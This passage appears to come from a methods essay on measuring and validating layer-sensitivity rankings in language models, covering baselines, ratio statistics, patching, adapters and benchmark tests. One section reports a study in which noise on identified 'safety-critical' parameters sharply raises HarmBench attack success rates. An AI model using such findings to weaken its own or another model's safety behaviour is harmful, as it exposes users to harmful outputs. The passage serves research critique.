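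*LoopCD* (2026) offers indirect evidence that difficulty matters. It studied Huginn, a language model that runs the same layers repeatedly for each token, and classed about 89 per cent of the generated tokens as easy. In solutions that had led to a correct answer, it replaced up to five tokens with words from the model's top three candidates. Accuracy fell much more when the replaced tokens were hard. But this test changed the text, not the layers, and an alternative word at a hard position may simply change how the solution continues.

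Tokens matched on probability can still differ in why they have that probability. One may be a name the model hasn't learned, while another may be one of several good synonyms. Matching the spread of probabilities over the whole vocabulary helps with this. Matching can also introduce selection bias. If factual names are usually hard to predict and story words usually easy, the sample will contain names that happen to have unusually high probabilities and story words that happen to have unusually low ones. A small disturbance would then tend to raise the loss on the names and lower it on the story words. Using a second model's probabilities for the matching reduces this bias.

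The ratio also doesn't measure how much a layer contributes to computation that both tasks need. If every prediction depends heavily on layer 2, that layer's ratio is close to 1.

### Random parameters in equal number

A method that claims to find the important parameters should do more damage with them than with the same number of random ones. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score each parameter $\theta_i$ by

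$$\left|\sigma(\theta_i)\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

$V$ is the average probability, according to a second model, that an answer to a harmful request is safe. The factor $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a standard deviation that stands for how much the parameter is likely to change. They added Gaussian noise to the highest-scoring parameters and recorded the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with. These are the results on a test called HarmBench, with noise on 1 per cent of the parameters:

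| Model | No noise | Random parameters | Best competing method | Highest-scoring parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.2 |

The control adds noise to the same number of randomly chosen parameters, so it rules out the possibility that noise on any 1 per cent of parameters would have the same effect. It does not cancel the downstream gain, because the derivative of $V$ contains the Jacobians of the later layers. The random parameters are also spread over the whole model, while many of the highest-scoring ones in ordinary language models lie in particular attention matrices in the middle layers. The control therefore can't show whether the method finds special parameters within those matrices or just sensitive matrices.

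Drawing the random parameters from the same matrices as the chosen ones, in the same proportions, would separate these explanations. It would also cancel most of the gain, since errors from both sets would pass through the same later layers. To compare layers, an experimenter could test the highest-scoring 1 per cent of parameters in each layer against a random 1 per cent of that layer. This would measure how concentrated the effect is within a layer, but not how much the layer matters.

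Random controls also need to be repeated. On another test, Llama3-70B's success rate was 34.2 without noise and 31.5 with noise added to a random 0.1 per cent of its parameters. A change of about three points can apparently arise by chance or from a difference in how the tests were run.

### Ratio, difference or residual

The same figures show why it matters whether we divide by a baseline or subtract it. For Llama3-8B, noise on the highest-scoring parameters raised the success rate by 43.8 points and random noise raised it by 0.3, a ratio of 146. If random noise had raised it by 0.1 points, the ratio would be 438. The difference is the more sensible measure here because it would change only from 43.5 to 43.7 points.

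A third option is a regression residual. The experimenter fits a line that predicts each layer's target score from its control score, and ranks the layers by how far they lie above it. Suppose that a line fitted to all 32 layers of an invented model predicts a target score of 0.02 plus 1.5 times the control score. Two of its layers then compare as follows:

| | Early layer | Late layer | Ranked first |
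|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 0.120 | 0.050 | Early |
| Control score | 0.060 | 0.010 | |
| Ratio | 2 | 5 | Late |
| Difference | 0.060 | 0.040 | Early |
| Residual | 0.010 | 0.015 | Late |

As before, the ratio is right if a gain multiplies both scores. With gains of 6 on the early layer and 1 on the late one, the target's reliance would be 0.02 and 0.05. The difference is right if general damage adds to the damage specific to the target. The residual uses a relation between the two scores that is fitted to the data, but the resulting ranking depends on the other 30 layers. For example, if the fitted line predicted a target score of 0.03 plus 1.2 times the control score, the residuals would be 0.018 for the early layer and 0.008 for the late one, putting the early layer first.

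Regression is most useful on logarithms:

$$\ln S_l(\text{target}) = a + b \ln S_l(\text{control}) + r_l.$$

If the slope $b$ is 1, ranking by the residual $r_l$ is the same as ranking by the ratio. A slope other than 1 can reveal a problem that the ratio hides. For example, suppose the layers differ mainly in gain, and the target score rises with the error while the control score rises with its square. The slope is then about 0.5, and the residuals remove a depth effect that the ratio would reverse.

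The regression can also remove too much. If early layers really contribute more to both tasks, the line includes that contribution in the baseline. Measurement noise in the control scores can make the regression remove too little, because it flattens the line and leaves some of the depth effect in the residuals.

### Which baseline suits which question

For predicting damage from errors of the size that will occur in use, the best score is an uncorrected one measured at the output. The other questions call for a control:

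| Question | Baseline | What stays in the score |
|---|---|---|
| How much damage will rounding this layer do? | None | Downstream gain, which is part of the damage |
| Which layers are most sensitive to errors of the same relative size? | Noise set as a fraction of the stream | Downstream gain |
| Does the network respond specially to this direction? | Random directions with realistic covariance | Extra gain for the direction |
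| Which contributions would matter most if all layers had the same gain? | Measured gain for random noise | Size and direction of the contribution |
| Where does compression create new errors? | Local error | Errors that later layers would absorb or ignore |
| Which layers does one task need more than another? | Control task of the same difficulty | Any remaining mismatch between the tasks |
| Has a method found special parameters within a layer? | Equal number of random parameters from the same matrices | General damage to the model |

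## How can a corrected layer ranking be checked?

A corrected ranking may be unstable, so that another sample of tokens would reverse it. Repeating the measurement under slightly different conditions exposes this. A ranking may also be repeatable and still put the wrong layers on top, and detecting that error requires evidence other than the scores.

### Varying the size of the disturbance

When a disturbance is small enough for the Jacobians to predict its effect, doubling it doubles the error at the output. Tarawneh checked nine language models for this by measuring

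$$G(\eta) = \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}$$

with noise of 0.2 per cent and again with noise of 1 per cent. KL divergence rises with the square of a small error, hence the square root. If a model responds in proportion, $G$ is the same at both noise levels, and the fivefold increase in noise multiplies the KL divergence by 25.

| Model | $G$ at 0.2% noise divided by $G$ at 1% | Resulting increase in KL divergence |
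|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 1.00 to 1.01 | About 25 times |
| Pythia-410M, 1B and 1.4B | 1.00 to 1.01 | About 25 times |
| Pythia-160M | 1.56 | 10 times |
| Pythia-70M | 1.87 | 7 times |

Tarawneh suspects that a few extremely large activations make the two small Pythia models respond out of proportion even to 0.2 per cent noise.

These tests disturbed all the layers at once, so a model can pass even if some of its layers would fail on their own. To check a ranking, an experimenter has to repeat the test on each layer separately. A departure from proportionality doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same in every layer. But suppose an early layer has 1.5 times the effect of a late one at 0.2 per cent noise. If raising the noise to 1 per cent reduces the early layer's effect per unit of noise by a factor of 1.87 and leaves the late layer's unchanged, the late layer will have the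 larger effect.

For scores based on the loss, the experimenter can measure the score at three or more disturbance sizes and plot its logarithm against the logarithm of the size. The slope is 1 for a first-order response and 2 for a second-order response, and should be the same for the hard and easy scores at every layer. The smallest disturbance should be well above the rounding error.

A score can pass this test and still fail to predict the damage from larger errors. In GPT-2 and the two largest Pythia models, accuracy halved when the product of the noise level and $G$ reached 1.0 to 1.5. By that rule, Pythia-410M should have lost half its accuracy at 3 to 5 per cent noise, but this didn't happen until the noise reached 12.6 per cent. Tarawneh has no explanation for this. A score meant to predict damage from coarse rounding should therefore also be tested with errors as large as the rounding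 will cause.

### Choosing the output measure

Tarawneh's first measurements on language models used the distance between logits, and the results varied erratically from model to model. Much of that distance was a shift common to all the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities. Compared with its value after subtracting the mean logit, the relative change in the logits was three to six times smaller in the two smallest Pythia models and almost three times larger in GPT-2 medium.

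KL divergence ignores such shifts. If a disturbance changes the logit of token $v$ by a small amount $\Delta z_v$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_v p_v\,(\Delta z_v)^2 - \Big(\sum_v p_v\,\Delta z_v\Big)^2\Big],$$

which is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A common shift has zero variance, and changes to very improbable tokens hardly count. Suppose one disturbance raises the logits of 10,000 tokens by 1, and each of them has a probability of one in a hundred million. Another raises the logit of a single token by 1, and that token has a probability of 0.5. The first moves the logits 100 times as far as the second, but its KL divergence is more than a thousand times smaller.

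No single measure captures every kind of damage. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the characters in GPT-2's input text. When they raised the share replaced from 30 to 50 per cent, the generated text differed more from the original (the normalised edit distance rose from 0.88 to 0.93), but the average loss fell from 7.2 to 6.7. A ranking of layers can also depend on the output measure, so it is worth computing the ranking with both KL divergence and the quantity that matters in practice, such as accuracy on factual questions.

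### How uncertain a ratio is

The usual confidence interval, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, can be badly misleading for a ratio with a small denominator. Fieller's method instead keeps every value $r$ for which the hard score minus $r$ times the easy score is within sampling error of zero:

$$(S_{\text{hard}} - r\,S_{\text{easy}})^2 \le 1.96^2\,\big(s_{\text{hard}}^2 + r^2 s_{\text{easy}}^2\big).$$

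Here $s_{\text{hard}}$ and $s_{\text{easy}}$ are the standard errors of the two scores, and the formula assumes that their errors are independent. For example, if the hard score is 0.020 with a standard error of 0.002, and the easy score is 0.0005 with a standard error of 0.0004, every ratio above about 15 satisfies the condition. Every ratio below about −70 also satisfies it, because the true easy score may be negative. The experimenter should leave such a layer unranked.

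An interval for the difference between two layers' scores is a better comparison than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because the same texts often raise or lower both scores. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) corrected a language model's activations towards their values on a clean input, using a correction of the same length at each of six layers, and measured the increase in the margin, which is how far the model favours the correct answer. The average increase was 0.269 at layer 52, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. Resampling whole groups of related cases gave an interval of 0.143 to 0.258 for layer 54's lead over layer 52, and 0.007 to 0.096 for its lead over layer 56, which only just excludes zero.

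For the hard-to-easy ratio, the experimenter can resample whole documents, recalculate every layer's ratio each time and count how often each layer ranks among the top five. To see how much of the ranking could be noise, the experimenter can also divide the easy tokens at random into two equal groups and use one as the target, which makes the true ratio 1 at every layer. If each group is as large as the original hard and easy groups, the spread of these ratios shows how much variation sampling error alone can produce. If the hard-to-easy ratios vary no more than that, their order is not evidence of real differences between layers.

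Too few noise samples can also distort the results. Tarawneh's early estimates of $G$ used five random draws, and their scatter of 10 to 20 per cent was nearly as large as the 25 per cent change with depth in the convolutional networks. This scatter made two predictions appear to fail, but they no longer did with 50 draws.

Neighbouring layers are not independent observations, which is a further problem for any statistical test. The residual stream after block 11 is the stream after block 10 plus block 11's output, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores. Any two scores that drift with depth will therefore correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated at the level of single layers.

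Chan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem for GPT-2's 144 attention heads. They asked whether heads that tend to copy words also recover more of the lost performance when their clean outputs are restored. Before correlating the two rankings, they removed whatever the head's layer and the size of its weights could predict. With recovery measured by the change in loss, the correlation was still 0.73 for replaced tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones. They could remove the layer's effect because each layer has twelve heads. With only one score per layer, an experimenter can remove a smooth trend with depth but not each layer's average.

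### Three maps of the same failures

External evidence can come from a different way of finding important layers. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared three of them on questions that models get right when the text is clean and wrong when it contains typos, scanning errors or similar corruption:

- **Divergence:** They averaged the token vectors after each layer and calculated one minus the cosine between the clean and corrupted averages.
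- **Activation patching:** They inserted one layer's clean vectors into the corrupted run and counted how many wrong answers became right.
- **Adapter repair:** They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, in about five neighbouring layers and measured the change in accuracy on corrupted questions.

Patching all layers at once should restore nearly every correct answer, so a model counted as confirmed only if this restored at least 80 per cent of them.

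| Model | Restored by patching all layers | Correlation of divergence and patching |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | At most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

In both confirmed models, patching worked best in layers where the corruption had changed the vectors least. The 95 per cent intervals for this correlation were −0.99 to −0.79 for Phi-3.5 and −0.98 to −0.45 for Llama-3. Labiosa and colleagues calculated them by resampling blocks of five neighbouring layers, to allow for dependence between layers.

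They estimate that each correlation rests on only three to five independent observations, but they report p-values below 0.001. Even if five independent layers were in exactly opposite orders on the two maps, a two-sided permutation test would give a p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply.

Depth alone could also produce the correlation in Llama-3, where divergence grows towards the output and patching works best near the input. Patching depends on depth because the model, while generating its answer, attends to information about the question stored at every layer. If the patch applies only while the model processes the question, clean vectors at layer 2 correct what all the later layers store, but clean vectors at layer 28 leave most of the corrupted information in place.

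The result for Phi-3.5 is harder to explain. Labiosa and colleagues describe its divergence as large in the early layers and smaller later, and patching peaked in layers 1 to 8. Two early peaks would normally correlate positively. A spike confined to the very first layers, followed by a low stretch and a partial rise, could reconcile the descriptions.

Labiosa and colleagues' results show that a researcher can't assume the layers with the largest change are the ones worth restoring. There are too few independent observations to support their stronger claim that the negative correlation alone rules out divergence and patching being noisy measurements of the same thing.

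Agreement between two maps can be just as hard to interpret. *It's How You Ask* (2026) replaced activations from one prompt with those from the same request written in a different gender-associated style. The KL divergence was 6.4 to 6.6 for layers 0 to 7 and fell to 5.4 by layer 22. Because simple classifiers could also read the style from early layers, the paper takes the two results as support for each other. But replacing the whole stream at every position makes the later layers compute the other prompt's output, so every layer gets the same high score. A high, nearly flat profile is therefore weak evidence that the early layers do anything special.

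### Repairing the layers that the maps pick out

The adapters gave a third ranking. The table shows the average change in accuracy on corrupted GSM8K questions, in percentage points, for the three models whose results Labiosa and colleagues considered usable:

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
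| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | Not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Hardly any adapter improved accuracy, so the results mostly show where training does harm. They only partly support Labiosa and colleagues' conclusion that the layers picked out by the other two methods are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, patching picked out layers 1 to 8, but adapters in layers 10 to 14 did far more damage than those in earlier layers. In Llama-3, layers 5 to 9 were the worst in the table, but when Labiosa and colleagues repeated the experiment and included layers 10 to 14, they found a loss of 12.2 points there.

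They attribute the harm to "cascade disruption", in which an early adapter changes the input of every later layer, even when the question is clean. To test this, they added up the divergence that each adapter caused in all the layers after it, and the total was largest for the earliest adapters. But an early adapter has more layers after it, so its total would be larger even if every adapter changed each later layer by the same amount. The adapters' effect also almost disappeared on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

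Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, had more success with early layers. They changed the names or number formats in GSM8K questions and studied the ones a model then got wrong. In Llama-3-8B, patching a single layer could correct 43 of 60 failures, and training only layers 3 to 5 corrected 25 of 222, or 11.3 per cent. However, because the model had already failed all 222 questions, this figure leaves out any that training made it get wrong, whereas Labiosa and colleagues measured accuracy on all questions. Han and colleagues also report no comparison with training other layers of Llama-3. The two studies therefore don't settle whether early layers are good places for repair.

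Labiosa and colleagues also tried to predict the best layers from two properties of the unmodified model, one of which was the size of the gradient at each layer. Both properties had correlated with the adapter results in three models. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, they predicted in advance that layers 8 to 11 would be best, but those layers were the worst. The earlier results had been wrong because the test software cut answers off after 100 tokens and scored unfinished answers as empty. With a longer limit, one adapter's effect changed from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 3.5.

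### Whether a shared profile means a shared gain

In Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the divergence profiles for GSM8K, MMLU and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) correlated above 0.95 with one another. Much of the profile therefore seems to depend on the model rather than the task, which is encouraging for baseline normalisation. If the downstream gain is similarly stable across tasks, dividing one task's scores by another's should remove most of it.

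But two profiles can correlate almost perfectly while the ratio between them changes with depth, as it would in the earlier example of errors that grow by 5 per cent per layer on hard tokens and 3 per cent on easy ones. That ratio has to stay constant, and a correlation doesn't measure whether it does.

The profiles also track corruption introduced through the input text, so they don't measure the downstream gain from each layer. Averaging over all the tokens in a question can hide differences between hard and easy tokens.

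A large change in the vectors does not always make the output much worse. On three new kinds of typing error, the final divergence was about four to five times as large in Llama-3 as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 still correctly answered 87 to 90 per cent of the questions it had got right without the errors, compared with 60 to 72 per cent for Phi-3.5.

### Benchmark results for the hard-to-easy ratio

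Hu and colleagues tested their method on three factual benchmarks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they also tested its two parts separately: setting each layer's number of experts with the ratio, and choosing experts with the help of a separate score. The averages cover six results, three from TruthfulQA, two from FACTOR and one from TriviaQA:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 48.01 |
| Layer budgets only | 48.42 |
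| Expert choice only | 49.27 |
| Both | 49.95 |

The ratio raised the average by 0.41 points alone and by 0.68 points when added to the expert choice. Most of the total 1.94-point improvement therefore came from choosing different experts, which doesn't depend on correcting the layer scores.

All six results rose slightly with the layer budgets, which is mild evidence of a real effect. But Hu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and the six results are not independent. On the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, the gain was 0.20 points, or fewer than two of the full benchmark's 817 questions. If the new budgets switched 5 per cent of the answers between correct and incorrect, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points.

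The full method also raised the average score of DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 38.12 to 43.57 and that of GPT-OSS-20B from 33.58 to 35.49. Most of the DeepSeek gain came from two of the TruthfulQA results, and its TriviaQA result fell slightly. Hu and colleagues did not test the layer budgets separately in these models, so the results add little evidence about the ratio.

They also compared the full method with a control that chose experts at random and averaged 44.02 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. This comparison shows that the choice of experts matters, but not whether the layer budgets were right. To judge the correction, a reader would need results for the same budget rule with uncorrected scores, or for a simple rule that gives deeper layers more experts, and Hu and colleagues report neither.

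### The missing experiment

Raw scores and ratios can differ in how unevenly they spread the experts, as well as in which layers they favour. A fair test would keep the spread fixed. The experimenter could take the 48 budgets that the ratio produces for Qwen3-30B-A3B and assign the same numbers to the layers in different orders, leaving the choice of experts to the ordinary router:

| How to assign the budgets | What a comparison with the ratio tests |
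|---|---|
| By uncorrected hard score | Whether dividing by the easy score helps |
| By depth, with the most for the last layer | Whether the scores add anything to a layer's position |
| By ratio, then shuffled within groups of four neighbouring layers | Whether differences between nearby layers are real |
| At random, repeated at least 20 times | Whether any uneven split would work as well |
| Eight experts in every layer | Whether an uneven split helps at all |

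If the ratio beats the uncorrected score but not the depth order, the correction has moved experts in a useful direction without identifying particular sensitive layers. This is a realistic possibility, because in the pruning experiments of Jing and colleagues, a schedule based only on position did nearly as well as their measured drift ratios for several models. Shuffling the ranking within small groups of neighboring layers tests this more directly, because it removes the finer information but keeps the trend with depth. If performance stays the same, the ranking of individual layers has no practical value.

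Each comparison needs enough questions to detect a small difference. If two assignments lead to different answers on 5 per cent of the questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.05/n}$ for $n$ questions. It takes about 12,500 questions for a difference of 0.4 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Measuring the loss on the correct answers could take fewer questions, because the loss can change even when the model's answer does not.

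### Planting a fact in a known layer

Checking whether a ranking identifies the right layers requires a model in which those layers are known, because a benchmark can only show that the ranking is useful. One way to get this is to make two copies of a model and train only layer 6 of one and only layer 30 of the other on the same invented facts. Training can stop when each copy gives the correct answers a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Words with similar probabilities in ordinary text then serve as the control.

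Other layers will still matter for the planted facts, because earlier ones have to recognise the subject of the question and later ones have to pass on the answer. The experimenter should therefore calculate the ratios before and after training and look for the layer where the ratio rises most. A good correction should pick out layer 6 in one copy and layer 30 in the other. A correction that favours early layers in both copies leaves some of the depth effect in place, and one that favours late layers in both overcorrects.

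Training one layer is probably safer than editing its weights directly. When Han and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B directly, most of the edited answers were malformed. Planted facts may also be stored differently from those a model learns in ordinary training, so passing this test would be necessary but not sufficient to validate the ranking. Because the experimenter chooses the target words, the test also doesn't check whether high loss identifies factual words well.

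As a control, the experimenter can also insert a block whose output is always zero. Noise added to the stream can still give this block a high raw score, but any corrected score meant to measure a layer's contribution must rank it last.

### A protocol

1. Write down the question that the ranking should answer, the baseline and the expected result before measuring anything.
2. Specify which vector to disturb, and measure the size of the disturbance relative to the stream at every layer.
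3. Measure each layer with at least three sizes of disturbance, and check that the target and control scores respond with the same slope.
4. Calculate the scores with KL divergence and with the loss or accuracy that matters in practice.
5. Resample documents to get intervals for the ratios and ranks, and leave a layer unranked if its control score might be zero.
6. Compare the ranking with depth alone and with the ratios from two random groups of control tokens.
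7. Test the method on a planted fact and on a block that does nothing.
8. Use the ranking for its intended purpose, and compare the result with uncorrected scores, a depth schedule and random orders at the same total cost.

Published results should include each layer's target and control scores as well as their ratio, since a ratio of 5 can come from 0.05 and 0.01 or from two numbers close to zero. Readers also need the numbers of documents, tokens and noise samples, the intervals, any negative scores, and the results for models that failed a check.
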